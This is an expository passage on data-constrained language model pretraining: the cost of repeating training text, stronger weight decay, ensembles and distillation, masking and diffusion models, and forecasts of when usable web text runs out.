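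Differences in text quality seem to matter less than Taylor and colleagues suspected when they trained Galactica. Xue and colleagues found similar degradation on Wikipedia and on C4. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their study on a collection of educational web pages, and P changed by only 5 percent. The predictability of the text does matter. When Chai and Xiong trained small models on separate sources for 16 epochs, the loss on computer code rose 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books did not rise.

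Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and Lovelace and colleagues fitted their penalty to models of at most about 1 billion. If R × N/U is the right quantity, a model a hundred times larger can safely repeat a dataset a hundred times larger just as many times. This extrapolates well beyond the controlled experiments, the largest of which are the 2023 team's runs with 8.7 billion parameters.

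### Repeating only part of the data

Stray duplicates in a web crawl repeat a few passages many times. Hernandez and colleagues did the same deliberately in a 2022 experiment, in which a small pool of repeated text supplied about 10 percent of all training tokens. The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. It is hard to convert this damage into wasted compute because they trained every model on the same number of tokens, whatever its size, and expressed the harm as an equivalent loss of parameters.

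In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from repetition as lost compute. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, with 90 percent of the training tokens always coming from text the model saw only once. The other 10 percent came from a repeated pool, which they made smaller as they increased the number of repeats. For the largest model, at 20 tokens per parameter, performance was worst at around 100 repeats of a pool of about 7 million tokens. That model was only as good as one trained without repetition on two-thirds of the compute.

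Leaving out the repeated tokens would have cut compute by only 10 percent, so training on them was worse than omitting them. Loss rose by only 1 to 4 percent across the different models and budgets, but this corresponds to a lot of compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The one-third figure is approximate because it depends on a curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted to just six runs.

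They suggest that the worst case lies in the middle because of a trade-off between memorizing and generalizing. A large pool repeated a few times has little extra influence on the model. A tiny pool repeated thousands of times has a lot of influence, but the model can memorize it without using much of its capacity. In between, the pool has a lot of influence and is large enough that memorizing it uses much of the model's capacity. They found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it is probably not peculiar to language models. Larger models reached the peak at fewer repeats of a bigger pool. The smallest model reached it at about 1,400 repeats, and the largest at about 155 according to a smoothed curve.

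The effect of repetition also depends on how the repeats are arranged. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary epochs with runs that repeated each block of text several times in a row. For the same total amount of repetition, the consecutive repeats raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Changing the order of the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. Concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer passages also raised the loss, but only by 0.004. Ordinary epochs avoid both problems because they space the repeats out and spread them over the whole dataset.

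Developers can also repeat one scarce source while mixing it with plentiful fresh text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in more than 2,000 runs with models of up to 805 million parameters, 15 to 20 passes over the scarce source could give the lowest loss on that kind of text, because the fresh text limits overfitting. The best number of passes still depends on the model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026), which used mixtures with 80 percent scarce mathematical text, 16 passes beat 8 at 50 million parameters, but 8 beat 16 at 520 million with half as many training tokens.

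## How far repetition and better training stretch the supply of text

The main experiments described so far did little to prevent overfitting, using a weight decay of 0.1 or none. Stronger regularization lets models learn considerably more from the same text, but it usually requires far more compute.

### Stronger weight decay

Each update shrinks the parameters by a fraction equal to the weight decay times the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. A weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001 therefore shrink the parameters by 0.01 percent per update. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it in the same direction, and patterns that recur across many passages do this more than the quirks of a single passage.

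Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than their 600-million-parameter one, even with the best number of epochs for each. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss, up to a model 140 times the size given by the Chinchilla ratio for that much text. The best number of epochs was still modest, at 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from making larger models usable.

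Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent but increased the loss of single-epoch runs at every compute budget. The lower setting is therefore better for a developer with enough fresh text. With 250 million unique tokens, their formula predicts that the higher setting becomes better above about 3.2 × 10^18 operations, roughly 170 times the compute that the Chinchilla ratio would allocate to that much text. At 10^19 operations, the model they recommended for standard weight decay (3 billion parameters, two epochs) had a perplexity of 23.13, compared with 20.34 for the one they recommended for strong weight decay (1 billion parameters, six epochs).

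### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues got a further gain from ensembles. They trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with a different random starting point and data order, and averaged the raw scores that the models turn into probabilities. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the minimum that Kim and colleagues estimated for a single model of any size.

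They expressed each gain as the amount of data that the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss:

| Recipe | Measured gain | Estimated limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.09 times (1.4 billion parameters) | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | 3.75 times (five models of 1.4 billion) | 5.17 times |

The standard recipe already includes repetition, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition. The figure of 5.17 comes from two successive extrapolations. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to ensembles of one to five models and extended it to infinitely many, then fitted another curve to four model sizes and extended that to infinite size. They found a similar gain with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which suggests that the multiple does not shrink as datasets grow, but the largest training sets are about ten thousand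 times larger than the largest they tested.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain why averaging helps. In their simplified mathematical model, the expected error of an ensemble of E models is:

ensemble error = shared error + (single-model error − shared error)/E

Averaging cannot remove the shared error, which arises partly because the models all learned from the same text. The rest of the error comes from random differences between the models. In the case they analyzed most closely, this random part keeps growing during long training, so an ensemble can train for longer before its loss rises. This matches their experiments on 10 to 100 million tokens, where single models did best after about 9 to 14 epochs and ensembles did best later. In the same experiments, four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width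 trained with about the same compute. Kim and colleagues likewise found that ensemble members should train for about twice as many epochs as a model used alone, with half the weight decay.

If each of the five 1.4-billion-parameter models trained for 16 epochs, as that rule implies, the ensemble used about 11,000 times the compute needed to train a model on 200 million tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but developers can avoid most of it through distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single new model of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the distilled model 3.36, so distillation kept 83 percent of the ensemble's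 improvement.

In a more practical test, they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The comparison favors the ensemble, because the single model used an earlier team's settings. Without an ensemble, using smaller batches and repeating the 4 billion tokens raised the average from 30.6 to 35.8 percent. Stronger weight decay did not help in this test.

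### Random masking and diffusion models

Hiding parts of a repeated passage also makes it harder to memorize. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token both in the original passage and in a copy with randomly chosen tokens hidden, or masked. Because the hidden tokens change each time, the model can't rely on the exact wording. With 100 million unique tokens and strong weight decay already in use, masking lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. From a scaling law fitted to their runs, Xu and colleagues estimate that masking is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Masking requires an extra prediction pass over every batch.

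Random masking is also the basis of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. Earlier studies had found that these models beat ordinary ones when both were trained on many repetitions of a small dataset. Xu and colleagues reproduced that result at a weight decay of 0.1, where a 257-million-parameter diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model had 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The loss reported for diffusion models is an upper bound on their true loss, so the two kinds are about equal, and most of the earlier advantage came from training the ordinary models with too little weight decay.

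Diffusion models may tolerate even more epochs. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a scaling law to more than 21,000 training runs. The law predicts that a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model could train on a trillion unique tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss began to rise. Such a run would process 1.1 quadrillion tokens, so this is a long extrapolation, and it doesn't show how much the later epochs would help. The paper also found that in single-epoch training, diffusion models need two to five times as much data as ordinary models for the same compute, so some of the repetition makes up for this greater need for data.

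### When the public web runs out

The best-known forecast of when developers will run out of text is by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, who revised it in 2024. They estimated the supply in three steps:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 510 trillion tokens (range 130 to 2,100 trillion) |
| Share good enough to train on | 10 to 40 percent |
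| Gain from repeating it | 3 to 5 times |
| Effective supply | about 400 trillion tokens |

The total is estimated from the size of Google's index, assuming about 250 billion pages, about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the number of pages could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

The estimate of the usable share comes from filtering experiments. In one, models did best on the top tenth of a web crawl, and adding the rest seemed no better than repeating that tenth. To estimate the gain from repetition, Villalobos and colleagues started from the 2023 study by Muennighoff's team, which they read as allowing a factor of 3 to 15. They lowered the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of epochs.

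The training sets of notable language models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3 in 2024 would become 400 trillion in less than four years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on compute, and concluded that a single training run would use the entire supply between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio, the date comes about a year earlier.

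The 2028 date already includes repetition, so adding more years to account for four epochs would count that gain twice. Without repetition, the usable supply would be only about 100 trillion tokens, and the same growth would exhaust it around 2026.

### How many years a multiple buys

If demand grows 2.4 times a year, a method that makes the text go m times as far delays the shortage by log(m)/log(2.4) years. These are calculations from the multiples reported above, each taken separately:

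| Method | Multiple | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Four epochs, values measured by Chai and Xiong | 2.8 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Four epochs, 2023 formula | 3.73 | 1.5 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles, estimated limit | 5.17 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited epochs, 2023 formula | 16.4 | 3.2 |

The lower values for four epochs come from models of 59 million to 1 billion parameters that Chai and Xiong trained on the same billion tokens. On average, a repeated token was worth 81 percent as much as a fresh one for the smallest model and 59 percent as much for the largest. If those values hold for larger runs, the forecast's range of 3 to 5 times is slightly too high for four epochs, though correcting it would move the forecast date by only a few months.

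Multiplying the supply of text by a fixed amount delays the shortage only briefly, because demand keeps multiplying too. Each doubling of the supply adds about ten months. Even unlimited epochs would push back the 2028 date by only about 1.6 years, rather than 3.2, because they would replace the gain of about four times that the forecast already includes. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private text from social media and messaging apps could bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and seriously violate users' privacy.

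The gain of 5.17 times could come on top of repetition and move the median to about 2030, but only with far more compute than the forecast expects. When the text runs out, developers would have about 16 times the compute needed for one pass over the usable text at the Chinchilla ratio. In the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay only started to help at well over 100 times the compute for one such pass, and the five-model ensemble used thousands of times as much. The threshold may be different for large models, but for now these methods look more useful for a small language or a specialist field, where developers already have that much compute relative to the text.

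How fast training sets grow matters more than any of these multiples. If they grew by only 1.5 times a year, training for four epochs would delay the shortage by more than three years. Training methods that needed less data every year would similarly slow the growth in demand, rather than add to the supply once. Villalobos and colleagues expected such improvements, along with generated text and data from other domains, to overcome the shortage.

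### What developers were doing by 2026

Some recent figures suggest demand has grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that corresponds to about 18 trillion training tokens. If training sets had grown 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 86 trillion by 2026.

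This comparison is rough. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same compute would cover about 41 trillion tokens. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the compute figure includes training after pretraining, which leaves less compute for pretraining itself. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not all, so the largest may have used more.

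Eighteen trillion tokens is less than a fifth of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens in the forecast. Yet Chudnovsky and colleagues write that the high-quality public text used for the leading models has already run out and that developers must repeat it. They cite other work for this claim in their introduction and did not measure it themselves. The forecast and the claim can both be true, because a strict definition of "high-quality" leaves far fewer than 100 trillion tokens.

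*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much filtering and removing duplicates reduce the supply of web text. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.8 billion after removing spam, non-English pages and other unsuitable text. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents, or about 8 trillion tokens. Academic papers, code and other sources brought the pool to 9.3 trillion tokens. Training on 18 trillion tokens from this pool would require going through all of it about twice. The indexed web holds far more text, but much of it is in other languages or would fail these filters.

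The Olmo developers had more text than they needed and still chose to repeat some of it. They trained for a single epoch on a mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, but the mixture itself contained repeats:

| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in the mixture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
| Academic documents | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
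| Papers from arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |

They chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixtures, and limited the repetition of any one source to roughly four to seven times, citing the 2023 findings on diminishing returns. They also repeated the better web pages, drawing all the web text in the mixture from about a third of the available web documents. With repeats, this text was more than half the size of the full web pool. "One epoch" in a developer's report can therefore include several passes over the best material.

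Developers can also vary the text between passes, for example by having a language model rephrase it. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which text generated from the original training data helped models learn more from that data. In their own distillation experiments, a new 300-million-parameter model trained on the original text plus the output of a single model of the same size did better than the model that had generated the output. Keeping the original text matters because models trained repeatedly on generated text alone can lose the variety of human writing. Simpler variations help less. When Chai and Xiong split the same words into different tokens on each pass, it helped only when they repeated the text heavily.
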